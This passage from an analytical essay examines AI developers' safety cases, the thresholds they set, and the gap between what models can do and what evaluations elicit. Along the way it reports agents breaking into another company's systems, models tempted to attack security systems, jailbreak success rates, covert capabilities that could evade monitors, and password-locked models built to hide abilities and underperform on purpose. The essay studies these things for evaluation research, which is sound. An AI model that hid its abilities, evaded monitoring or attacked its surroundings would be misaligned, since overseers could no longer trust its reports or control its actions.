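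| Pace of improvement between models | Roughly steady, with low confidence |

Most of the tests of independent research ability were saturated: the model scored so close to the maximum that they could no longer register gains. A saturated test still shows a minimum level of ability, but an inability argument needs tests that the model fails. For the second set of tasks, Anthropic had chosen 0.6 as the score below which it could rule out the abilities of an entry-level researcher, and Opus 4.6 scored slightly higher. Under a strict version of the reversed rule, that score would have been enough for Anthropic to assume the model had those abilities unless other evidence ruled them out.

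The other evidence was mainly the survey, in which staff judged whether, with better scaffolding and tools, the model was more likely than not to be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Staff said it couldn't manage ambiguous week-long tasks and lacked the knowledge of the organisation needed to set priorities. The safety case had therefore come to depend on the model's weaknesses in particular areas.

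The evaluation organisation METR found the survey too weak for the purpose in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The lowest answer available was a chance below 50%, so a respondent who thought the chance was 40% would have counted as evidence that the model was safe. The break-even chance was around 1%, so sixteen such answers could not justify leaving the protections off. Five people had first given a higher answer. After Anthropic contacted them individually, four chose "below 50%" and the fifth never answered the question directly. The original version of the review, which METR published alongside an updated one in May, criticised Anthropic for counting the missing answer as a negative.

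METR also raised a common objection to arguments that rely on a model's weaknesses. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, and people only chose the direction of research, progress could still speed up enormously. A model's inability to replace a researcher doesn't rule this out.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on the fact that, after months of public use, there were no credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field of research. Anthropic's conclusion was probably right, but its case didn't establish it.

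Anthropic changed the threshold in a policy that took effect in July 2026. According to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the new threshold is met when capabilities improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic's August risk report covered Model 2, an unreleased system that staff already used heavily. In it, the company judged that it had not reached the threshold, but it was less confident than before because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*.

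According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version of that report put the speed-up at "not yet" a factor of two, while the private version added that it was plausible the company had exceeded that factor. METR calculated from one of the private indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast as before.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR released its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) the same day. Most of the team thought that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October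 2025, although 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

According to Brinsa, METR's main estimate from benchmark scores was 1.9, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If that is a 95% interval, treating it as a rough range of probabilities gives a 35% to 40% chance that the true figure was above 2. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Anthropic also had a fairly slow period before late 2025, which may make the later speed-up look larger than it was.

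Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, thinks the evidence shows that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. The company wrote in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

Anthropic handled this uncertainty differently from the uncertainty about Opus 4. In 2025 it added protections because it couldn't show that the model was well below a threshold. In August 2026 it reported that it had not reached a threshold, though it privately thought it plausible that it had. The reversed rule would have required it to report that it had. This would have made less difference than one might expect, because the August report already contained a long argument of the sort Anthropic expected to need once a model crossed an earlier version of the research threshold. Anthropic (2025) had tried out that sort of argument in a pilot risk report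 for Opus 4.

### An advantage when skills are uneven

The best reason to adopt the reversed rule is that a developer can follow it without an accurate picture of what the model can do. An inability argument fails if the developer is wrong about how the model's skills are related. Under the reversed rule, a developer that doesn't know how those skills are related can't rule out the danger, so it adds protections. If it waited for proof of danger instead, the same ignorance would lead it to treat the model more leniently.

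The two invented models from the introduction show how this would work. The very uneven but predictable model had a typical prediction error of 0.34 standard deviations, and the smoother but unpredictable one had an error of 0.80. Suppose danger begins at a score of 2, and a developer may skip the protections only if the predicted score is at least two typical errors below that. The developer could then skip them for the first model at predicted scores up to 1.32, but for the second only up to 0.40. A reviewer doesn't have to know which untested skills the second model has, only that the tests predict them badly.

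The rule also gives developers a reason to improve their tests, because a convincing result is the only way to avoid having to add safeguards. Wrongly assuming that a model has a capability is usually easier to correct than wrongly ruling it out. Anthropic could remove the classifiers from Opus 4 if they proved unnecessary, but a developer can't recall a model's weights after publishing them.

### What sets off the alarm

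Despite these advantages, the rule needs tests to decide which models fall under it. Taken literally, "cannot rule out" applies to every model, since nobody can test everything, so companies apply the rule only to models that come worryingly close to a threshold. OpenAI acted on Astra because its scores rose sharply, while Anthropic could exempt Sonnet 3.7 because it found the model far enough below the threshold.

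A model that raises no concern therefore gets no extra protection, and the judgment that it raises no concern is itself an inability argument. The rule works well when evaluators know which skill to worry about but are unsure how strong it is. It does not protect against a dangerously strong skill that nobody thought to test, and uneven capabilities make that kind of oversight more likely.

Saturation also makes the alarm less reliable. METR tried to estimate how long a software task an early version of Claude Mythos could complete half of the time, measuring length by how long the task takes a person (The Decoder, *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*). Its estimate was at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities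 were becoming harder to measure.

If a developer's tests are saturated and can't distinguish a model just below the threshold from one far above it, a strict developer would assume the model has the ability and apply safeguards until better tests exist. Anthropic's February decision shows how easily a company can instead replace a test that no longer rules out the ability with weaker evidence that seems to rule it out.

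### Who writes the threshold

Companies also choose the thresholds and can change them. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has headings for updated thresholds on automated AI research and on new biological and chemical weapons.

Rewording a threshold can improve it. METR had complained that Anthropic's February case overlooked rapid progress without full automation, which the new threshold covers. The pace of progress is also easier to measure than whether a model could do a colleague's job. But the change came when models were already close to the old threshold, and the new one raised other questions, such as which earlier period to use as the baseline. The estimate was 1.9 and the threshold 2, so a modest change in the baseline could put the estimate over the threshold.

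This matters more under the reversed rule than under an ordinary threshold. A company that can't rule out danger can avoid the burden by producing better evidence or by adopting an easier definition, and changing the definition takes less work. An outside body could reduce the temptation by fixing the wording in advance, or by requiring the company to judge any model already in development under both the old and new definitions.

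### False alarms

Adding safeguards to a harmless model also has drawbacks, including for people with good reasons to use it. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks, and warned that the new safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Defenders also lose out, because a model that finds flaws is useful to the people who have to fix them. OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

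Governments can impose similar delays. AI Safety Newsletter's *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* describes how the US government asked Anthropic to restrict two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, over concerns about their cyber abilities, and how Anthropic later released them again. OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" at the government's request, and made it public about two weeks after announcing that it was working with officials on the risks.

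The more burdensome a precaution is, the more doubt about safety should be required before using it. Anthropic's classifiers for Opus 4 blocked a narrow range of requests and needed only a moderate amount of extra computation, so a small chance of danger was enough to justify them. A long pause is far more disruptive. If a needless pause were a tenth as bad as the harm it might prevent, pausing would be justified only when the chance of that harm was above about 9%, instead of 1%. A sensible version of the rule would therefore call for light protections at the first serious doubt and more burdensome ones as the evidence grows. OpenAI did something like this with Astra, pausing only the work that didn't meet the new security requirements.

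Three decisions are too few to show how often such alarms are false. Later tests confirmed the alarm about Astra, nobody has settled the one about Opus 4, and Anthropic may have raised the one about automated research too late.

### Safeguards need a case of their own

Once a developer assumes that its model is dangerous, safety depends on the protections, and it has to show that they work. The evidence for that has many of the same weaknesses as evidence of inability. On OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement. But if an attacker could make 20 independent attempts, each with an 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one would work is

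$$1-0.915^{20}\approx 83\%$$

The calculation leaves out OpenAI's other safeguards, such as classifiers and monitoring across conversations, which may block the answer or expose the attacker. It also treats the test prompts as typical of real attacks. To estimate the actual risk, a reviewer would need to know how often all the safeguards fail together, which the refusal rate doesn't measure.

OpenAI also had to consider whether Astra would do something harmful that nobody had asked for. After agents broke into another company's systems in July, OpenAI built tests that tempted a model to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of the tests when its usual safeguards were off, while Astra never did. OpenAI doesn't give the number of tests, and zero attempts in 30 tests would be much weaker evidence than zero in 3,000. The evidence would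 also be weaker if Astra could recognize the tests as artificial.

A protection can also fail because nobody switched it on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* covers a disclosure in the August risk report. The Level 3 classifiers didn't run on chats with Anthropic's contractors from May 2025, when the company first released a model with these classifiers, until April 2026. A safety case based on how well the classifiers blocked dangerous requests would have been wrong about those chats even if all its test results were accurate.

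Safety cases tend to rely on inability again at this stage. The first claim in Anthropic's August case about misaligned models is that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities they could use without anyone noticing. The company later lists as a limitation that these capabilities may be stronger than it believes. A developer that relies on monitoring has to assume that the model can't evade the monitor, and a model with uneven skills might be unexpectedly good at evading it.

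Shifting the argument from the model's abilities to the developer's safeguards does help in some ways. A developer designs its own safeguards, so it can inspect them, add more layers and repair the ones that fail. It can do none of this with an unknown ability of the model. This approach is also closer to the safety engineering that Feakins and colleagues want.

### Whether companies will make the stronger case

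Some critics doubt that companies will ever produce high-assurance safety cases, meaning arguments strong enough to convince an independent reviewer that the risk of catastrophe is very low. Without an inability argument, a developer has to argue from control or trustworthiness, and the methods for showing either are immature. Improving them might take years, while a competitor could release a similar model within months. The critics expect a company that can't finish its case to accept a weaker argument rather than stop for an unknown length of time.

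Anthropic's record gives them some support. In February the company made the simplest kind of safety case, about a model whose risk METR agreed was very low, and METR still found the evidence inadequate. Arguments about safeguards on stronger models will be harder to make. By August Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from very low to low, but Axios reports that it was not slowing development broadly.

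Independent review is improving, though it remains limited. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the spring review but did not. By November it could only redact confidential information, but it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. That may be a good reason, but outsiders still can't check the argument.

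OpenAI's conduct over Astra counts against the most pessimistic version of the view. The company delayed a valuable product, paused some training for two weeks after the July break-in, and held back its largest training runs for longer while it set stricter security requirements. It restarted one of those runs on 28 August. Companies will evidently accept a costly delay of some weeks, but these decisions don't show whether one would wait as long as a high-assurance case might take.

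If the critics are right, developers following the reversed rule will often treat a model as dangerous and release it anyway, with the best safeguards they have. A regulator that adopted the rule would have to specify what happens when a developer can neither rule out the danger nor show that its safeguards are adequate. In these three decisions, the companies chose for themselves what to do in that situation.

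## How much capability evaluations miss

Every inability argument includes a claim that the testers tried hard enough. If they didn't, the model can do more than the test showed, and the difference is called the elicitation gap. A safety margin is meant to cover this gap, so a developer needs a rough estimate of its size. Nobody can measure the full gap, because nobody knows the best way to elicit a model's capabilities. Researchers instead compare a weaker set-up with a stronger one, which gives a lower bound on what the weaker one missed.

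### Five ways to get more out of a model

Suppose a model fails to find the hidden string in a practice hacking exercise. A tester who wants to know whether it really can't has five main options:

- change the prompt, for example by including a solved exercise or asking the model to reason before it acts
- add tools and scaffolding, such as code-breaking software or a program that shows the model the result of each command
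- allow more attempts
- allow more computation at run time, so that the model can reason for longer and recover from mistakes
- fine-tune the model on similar exercises

An early attempt to compare such methods came from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They estimated how much extra training computation would have improved a model's score by the same amount. If a model trained with computation *C* reaches a certain score with the help of a method, and a model without that help would need *C′* to reach the same score, then

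$$\text{compute-equivalent gain}=\frac{C'}{C}$$

Davidson and colleagues surveyed methods for improving a model after its initial training. Most of the methods improved performance as much as using over 5 times more training compute would, and some as much as using over 20 times more. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. GPT-4's training compute cost an estimated $50 million, and 1% of that is $500,000, so many more people can afford to improve such a model than to train one. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues suggested a safety buffer, with protections starting before a model reaches a dangerous level.

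The same method could produce a large gain on one test and none on another. Toolformer, a small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, had a gain above 20 on tests of mathematics and factual knowledge. It had no significant gain in translation, even though one of its tools was a translator. Training a model on examples of people following instructions produced a gain above 3,900 at following instructions, but none on many other language tests.

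These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues relied on the papers that introduced the methods rather than running their own experiments, and the researchers who wrote those papers had an incentive to choose tests that favored their methods. When Davidson and colleagues re-estimated the gain from step-by-step reasoning with newer models and different tests, it was smaller.

### Better agents or better models

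InterCode-CTF is a set of 100 hacking exercises at about high-school level. Two early studies reported 29% and 40%, and a later one reported 72%. Then *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reported 95% with fairly simple methods.

That rise is not all due to elicitation. The 29% was for Google's Gemini 1.0 and the 40% for GPT-4. Turtayev and colleagues also left out 15 of the 100 exercises as unsolvable, mostly because these needed internet resources that weren't available. GPT-4's 40 successes are 47% of the remaining 85.

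Their own runs on those 85 exercises make it possible to separate the effect of the model from the effect of elicitation.

| Model | Agent | Attempts | Exercises solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Original | 1 | 40 |
| GPT-4o | Original | 1 | 26 |
| o1-preview | Original | 1 | 49 |
| GPT-4o | Original | 10 | 43 |
| GPT-4o | Improved | 5 | 79 |
| GPT-4o, with o1-preview making the plan | Improved | 5 | 81 |

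Better elicitation raised the number of exercises GPT-4o solved from 26 to 79, and having the newer o1-preview make the plan added only two more. With the original agent, GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4. An evaluator who compared the two models using that agent would have misjudged both the size of the gap between them and which was more capable.

Extra attempts explain part of the gain, since giving the original agent ten tries raised GPT-4o's score from 26 to 43. The improved agent contributed more. It had the model plan and reason before each action, and it provided more hacking tools and 30 turns instead of 10. Turtayev and colleagues tested some of these components separately, and removing any one of them reduced the number of exercises solved by between two and eight. The drop of eight came from switching off a GPT-4o feature that keeps answers in a fixed format, so some of the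 gain from elicitation still depended on what the newer model offered.

Memorization may also have helped. When Turtayev and colleagues told an agent to submit answers without doing the exercises, it got nine right. Seven of those seemed easy enough to solve at a glance, but the team couldn't rule out that some answers had been in the training data.

Gains this large usually need a poor starting point. The original agent let the model see only its last five actions, with each result cut to 500 characters. METR (2024) started with a better agent and found smaller gains. OpenAI's training after the initial phase had already raised GPT-4's success rate on a mixed set of 195 tasks from 5% to 30%. METR then improved the prompts and tools and trained a second model to choose among eight possible actions at every step. These changes raised the rate to 38%, but the increase was not statistically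 significant. Two publicly available agents did worse than METR's simplest one, so a more elaborate agent can also make a model look less capable.

More recent results on scaffolding are similar. Claude Code and Codex are commercial coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI optimized for their own models. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares them with the organisation's plainer scaffolds on long tasks, mostly in software. When METR repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code in 50.7% of the samples and GPT-5 did better with Codex in only 14.5%, so neither product showed a clear advantage. Both are meant for work alongside a person who checks in, so they may not be the best scaffolds for a model working alone. Still, the comparison is decent evidence that a competent tester doesn't miss much software capability by using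 a simple scaffold.

### Letting the model run for longer

Models can complete much longer hacking tasks when testers let them work for longer. Testers usually limit a run by the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the time horizon of the best models from about 2 hours to about 14. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

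The extra computation is cheap. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports tests with the security company Irregular. Models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. The average run cost about $10, and none cost more than $60. The non-expert attacker in Goemans and colleagues' template has up to $1,000, enough for about a hundred average runs.

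AISI found that each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If *d* is that number, a tester can estimate the score at a larger budget *B* from the score at a smaller budget *B₀*:

$$\text{score}(B)\approx \text{score}(B_0)+d\log_2\frac{B}{B_0}$$

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. The token budget doubles about 4.6 times, and each doubling adds about 5.4 points. If the danger level were 20%, a developer who tested at 2 million tokens would seem to have a margin of 15 points, but an attacker would reach the danger level with about 14 million tokens. Gains can't continue at this rate indefinitely, since no score can pass 100%, but the example shows why developers have to consider the attacker's budget when they choose a margin.

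A fixed token limit also cuts off the longest tasks first, and serious attacks tend to be long. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour, and billions for one that takes a week. On a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished with a budget below 30 million tokens.

AISI keeps the 2.5 million limit for its regular time horizon estimates because, without it, models succeed too often for the institute to calculate a horizon. This is a sensible way to compare models, but a developer who treated a model's score as the most it can do would badly underestimate its abilities.

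The gap also grows as models improve. For models released over the previous year, AISI found that time horizons rose about 60% more steeply when measured with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. A margin based on last year's model may therefore be too small for this year's.

Outside hacking, the benefit of longer runs varies widely. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic much larger budgets than usual on five tests and let the models submit answers repeatedly. The gains below are in percentage points, except the budget gain for HealthBench, which is in points on its own scale.

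| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain from larger budget | Gain from first answer to best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
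| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The two kinds of gain overlap, so they can't be added together. Both are also measured using a model's best answer, so a user gets the full benefit only if they can tell which answer is best. That is often easy for an attacker, who can see whether a break-in worked. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25.2 points when the models learned whether each one was right, and 9.3 when they did not.

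The low figures for the two programming tests partly reflect the large budgets that testers already use. AISI reports that scores on those tests rose by about 25% when the budget increased from 1 million to 10 million tokens. HealthBench's usual budget is tiny, but a budget hundreds of times larger added almost nothing. A developer who looked only at token budgets would have concluded that HealthBench had no elicitation gap and missed the gain from letting a model try again.

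### Abilities hidden on purpose

Clymer and colleagues rely on fine-tuning to show that a failure is real. To check whether fine-tuning works, researchers need a model known to have the ability in question. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then fine-tuned the locked models without the password and measured how much of the hidden ability came back.

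For tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred. Demonstrations from one area of mathematics also unlocked performance in the others, usually even when each area had its own password.

There were three kinds of failure:

- **Weak demonstrations.** When the demonstrations came from a poorer model, performance often stayed far below the hidden level, however many there were.
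- **Poor exploration.** Reinforcement learning often recovered the ability, but it did badly when the locked model almost never produced a good answer to reward. This happened in mathematics with a model that imitated a very weak one.
- **The wrong field.** Training on a subject where no ability had been locked did little to unlock the subjects where it had.

The problem with weak demonstrations matters most for an inability argument. It can arise even for skills that human experts have, because testers may use whatever examples are available. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude, and they think their own results weaken the conclusions from such tests.

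Real hidden abilities may be harder to find than these. Greenblatt and colleagues trained the strong behaviour into the model, so it was probably easy to recover. In a small experiment with models locked from the start of their training, unlocking took two to four times as many examples. This kind of fine-tuning also doesn't measure what new tools would add. And a capable model might deliberately underperform in ways that are harder to undo than a password.

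### Old models in new papers

A safety case may also draw on published research, for instance when experts judge which attacks are realistic. That research often describes models weaker than the best available. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined 18,574 papers that test language models in fields such as medicine, law and coding. They placed the models on an index of general capability from the research group Epoch AI.

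The strongest model in the median paper was 10.45 points behind the best model available at the time of testing. This gap was about 1.3 times the one between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it was growing by about four points a year. Only 21.2% of the full papers on reasoning models stated whether the reasoning mode was on. About half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than about the models tested.

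The headline figure is probably too high. Most papers don't say when they ran their tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the dates. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested models with a score on the index, the median distance was 3.52 points. Gringras and Salahshoor also didn't repeat any tests, so nobody knows how many results would change with a better model.

This lag comes mostly from researchers' choice of model, so it isn't strictly an elicitation gap. A developer can avoid it by testing its own newest model, but it still affects a red team that drops an attack from its list because published studies found that "AI" couldn't manage it.

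### A margin that was too small

Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 provide real scores for checking a margin. In one test, the model had to speed up a kernel, a small program that performs a core calculation on a computer chip. Anthropic estimates in the system card, the testing document released with the model, that an expert would take about 8 hours to achieve a 200-fold speed-up and about 40 hours to achieve a 300-fold one.

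With Anthropic's standard scaffold, the best speed-up was 190-fold. Suppose a developer had treated 300-fold as the danger level. The model's ability could then grow by a factor of

$$\frac{300}{190}\approx 1.58$$

before it got there. But with an experimental scaffold, the same model reached 427-fold, so the observed gap was

$$\frac{427}{190}\approx 2.25$$

The margin was too small to cover a gap of that size. To cover it, the developer would have had to reject any model that scored above about 133-fold with the standard scaffold.

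The choice of scale also matters. A factor of 2.25 in speed took the model from just under the 8-hour mark to well past the 40-hour mark, a more than fivefold rise in expert hours. A twofold margin would therefore have fallen much further short if the developer had set it in hours rather than in speed.

Anthropic's official threshold for the test was 100-fold, not 300-fold. Opus 4.6 had already passed it on average with the standard scaffold, so the test could no longer rule anything out. The two scores are also the best of many runs, and best results vary more than averages do. Even so, Anthropic saw the result as a sign that current tools were holding the model back, and it described the distance to its broader threshold for automated research as "unclear". The experimental scaffold was the best one Anthropic had tried, but a better one may exist, so the true gap may be larger than 2.25-fold.

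### Can one margin fit every task?

The evidence suggests that elicitation gaps vary considerably, even within closely related fields, so a developer can't assume that a gap measured on safe tasks also applies to dangerous ones.

METR's and AISI's results on longer runs can be compared because both measure ability as a time horizon. METR quadrupled Claude Opus 4.5's budget in Claude Code to 32 million tokens, and its horizon on mostly software tasks barely changed. AISI increased the budget for hacking tasks twentyfold, and the horizon grew sevenfold. If each doubling of the budget lengthened the hacking horizon by the same factor, quadrupling it would have made the horizon about 2.5 times as long. The models and starting budgets differed, so this comparison may overstate the difference between the fields. But a developer who used the software result to set a safety margin for hacking would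 have allowed for almost no gap between measured and actual ability.

The gap can also differ between attack and defence. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares AI agents on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, and on BOTS v1, which tests the investigation of attacks. Bigger budgets raised scores on the hacking exercises but did not meaningfully improve scores on the defensive ones. Developers may be tempted to replace offensive tasks with defensive ones, which are safer to use and share, but a developer who measured the gap that way here would have missed the improvement in hacking.

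OpenAI's work on gpt-oss helps explain such differences. Fine-tuning raised scores far more in biology than in cybersecurity, and Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology gain to removing refusals and adding a web browser. Neither change helped much with hacking. The original model never refused the cybersecurity tests, and even the version trained to use a browser didn't try it in 74% of cases. Browsing turned up something helpful only 4% of the time. The small gap in cybersecurity therefore reflects those methods and doesn't show that gaps in cybersecurity are small in general. AISI found a large gap there with newer models and longer runs.

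Some of this variation is predictable. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running a program, and least where feedback is weak or missing. This fits the results for hacking and HealthBench, but it fits Humanity's Last Exam less well, because models there gained 8.3 points from extra computation without tools or being told whether their answers were right.

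A developer could respond by using the largest gap it has seen anywhere as its margin. McFadyen and colleagues' figures allow a rough check of this approach. The average gain from larger budgets on the five tests was about 5 points, so a margin of that size would have been less than half of what FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam needed. For each test, a margin equal to the largest gain on the other four would have been enough, except on Humanity's Last Exam, where it would have fallen short by 0.2 points. But these gains are averages across models, and individual models varied widely. FrontierMath also had only 12 problems.

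The largest observed gap is therefore a better guide than the average, but using it as the safety margin makes inability harder to argue. A developer would have to treat models as possibly dangerous even on tasks like those in HealthBench, where larger budgets added almost nothing. The margin also wouldn't cover a gap larger than any the developer had measured. This is especially concerning for tasks too dangerous to test, because the developer has to use a margin measured on other tasks, where the same tools, attempts and computation may improve performance by a very different amount.

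## How well one skill predicts another

A margin measured on safe tasks is useful for dangerous ones only if performance on the two is linked, and an inability argument depends on the same link between its proxy tasks and the harmful ones. Researchers have measured such links in two main ways. They look for a general factor behind the scores of many models, or they rate what each question demands and use those ratings to predict which questions a model will get right.

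### Finding one factor in a table of scores

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed a single quantity, general intelligence, to explain it. Researchers now look for a similar quantity in AI models, often with a method called principal component analysis:

1. Make a table with a row for each model and a column for each test.
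2. Rescale each column to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that no test counts for more because its numbers are larger.
3. Find the weights (with squares adding up to 1) that make the weighted sum of a model's scores vary as much as possible between models. This sum is the first component.
4. Divide the variance of that sum by the total variance in the table. The result is the share of the variation that the component explains.

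If every pair of *n* tests has the same correlation *r*, the share is

$$\frac{1+(n-1)r}{n}$$

Forty unrelated tests would give a share of 2.5%, and forty tests that all correlate with one another at 0.5 would give about 51%. A related method, factor analysis, sets aside the part of each score that is unique to that test and often divides the rest among several factors.

### Between half and four-fifths of the variation

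The evidence for a general factor is strong. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) compared 29 models from the GPT-3 era on 27 tasks and found an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks. By the formula above, that corresponds to a first component that explains about 58% of the variation. But three factors described the data better than one: comprehension (33% of the variation), predicting the next word (31%) and reasoning (17%), which together explained 82% (the shares are rounded). Comprehension and reasoning correlated at 0.51, while word prediction and reasoning correlated at only 0.22, which was not clearly different from zero. With so few models, the analysis fitted the data rather poorly, as Burnell and colleagues acknowledge.

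A larger study, *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024), found that skills were more closely related. It compared 77 open models on eight standard tests in areas such as knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and the first three explained about 97%. The researchers also used these simple tests to forecast performance on harder agent tasks. Using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, they accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would work as an agent. This forecast is better evidence for an inability argument than the 80% figure, because it concerns a skill outside the eight tests and a model stronger than any used to make the forecast.

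Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) covers newer models and more varied tests, including vision and computer use. In this data, the first component explained only about half of the variation. A much smaller second component, barely distinguishable from noise, was higher for models that were good at agent tasks but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. It was named "Claudiness" because the models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude.

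These shares probably overstate how well the tests would predict an untested skill, because the method fits its weights to the same scores it then explains. Even at face value, the shares allow large prediction errors. A factor that explains 80% of the variation leaves a typical error of about 0.45 standard deviations in predicting a score, and one that explains half leaves about 0.71.

Across 17 tests, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of tests. Rank correlation compares the order of the models rather than their scores. The median was 0.79 for tests in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for tests in different categories. Epoch AI's method note gives these last two figures the other way round, but one would expect tests in the same category to correlate more strongly.

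Epoch AI also warns that a wide range of release dates raises the correlations, because a model from 2019 will score lower than one from 2025 on almost any test. Suppose two tests have a correlation of 0.73 across all models. Among models whose scores on the first test are only half as spread out, the correlation would fall to about 0.47, even though the underlying relationship between the tests was the same. A developer comparing its new model with one from a few months earlier is working with this narrower range of scores.

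### Why do the scores move together?

A general factor could arise in two ways, which Epoch AI calls "deep" and "contingent", and both would produce much the same test scores. In the deep case, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so raising it makes a model better at everything. In the contingent case, the abilities are separate, but developers work on them all at once because customers want them all.

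If the factor is deep, a dangerous skill rises along with the harmless ones, so developers can use a low general score in a safety case as decent evidence that the model lacks that skill. If the factor is contingent, a dangerous skill may be much weaker than the general score suggests because nobody is paying to develop it, or much stronger because somebody trained the model on a similar skill. The general score would then be weak evidence about any skill outside those usually developed for commercial use. Epoch AI considers the Claude component slight evidence that the factor is contingent, and developers' heavy spending on specialised training data somewhat stronger evidence.

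The number of factors also depends on which models and tests go into the table. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes another analysis that arrived at two factors, one of which was strongly related to performance on every test. One, two or three factors can each be right for a particular set of models, but a reviewer can't assume the next generation will have the same structure.

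### Rating what a question demands

The other approach rates what each question demands instead of comparing models with one another. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) wrote rubrics for 18 kinds of demand. Eleven concern abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other people's beliefs, and five concern fields of knowledge. The last two measure how unusual the question is and how much work it involves. Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and human raters checked a sample.

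After answering the questions, a model gets a level on each scale. This is the difficulty at which it has a 50% chance of success, according to *ADeLe*, Microsoft's summary of the project. In a simple example from Zhou and colleagues, a model with levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales should fail a question that requires 0, 4, 1 and 0, because it falls short on the second scale. For their actual predictions, they trained a statistical model on each AI model's successes and failures.

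They measured the predictor's accuracy with AUROC. If you pick at random one question the model got right and one it got wrong, the AUROC is the chance that the predictor gave the first a higher probability of success. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

| | New questions from familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks | Unfamiliar benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand scales, average of 15 models | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
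| Demand scales, GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Demand scales, OpenAI o1 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Fine-tuned language model as predictor, average | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |

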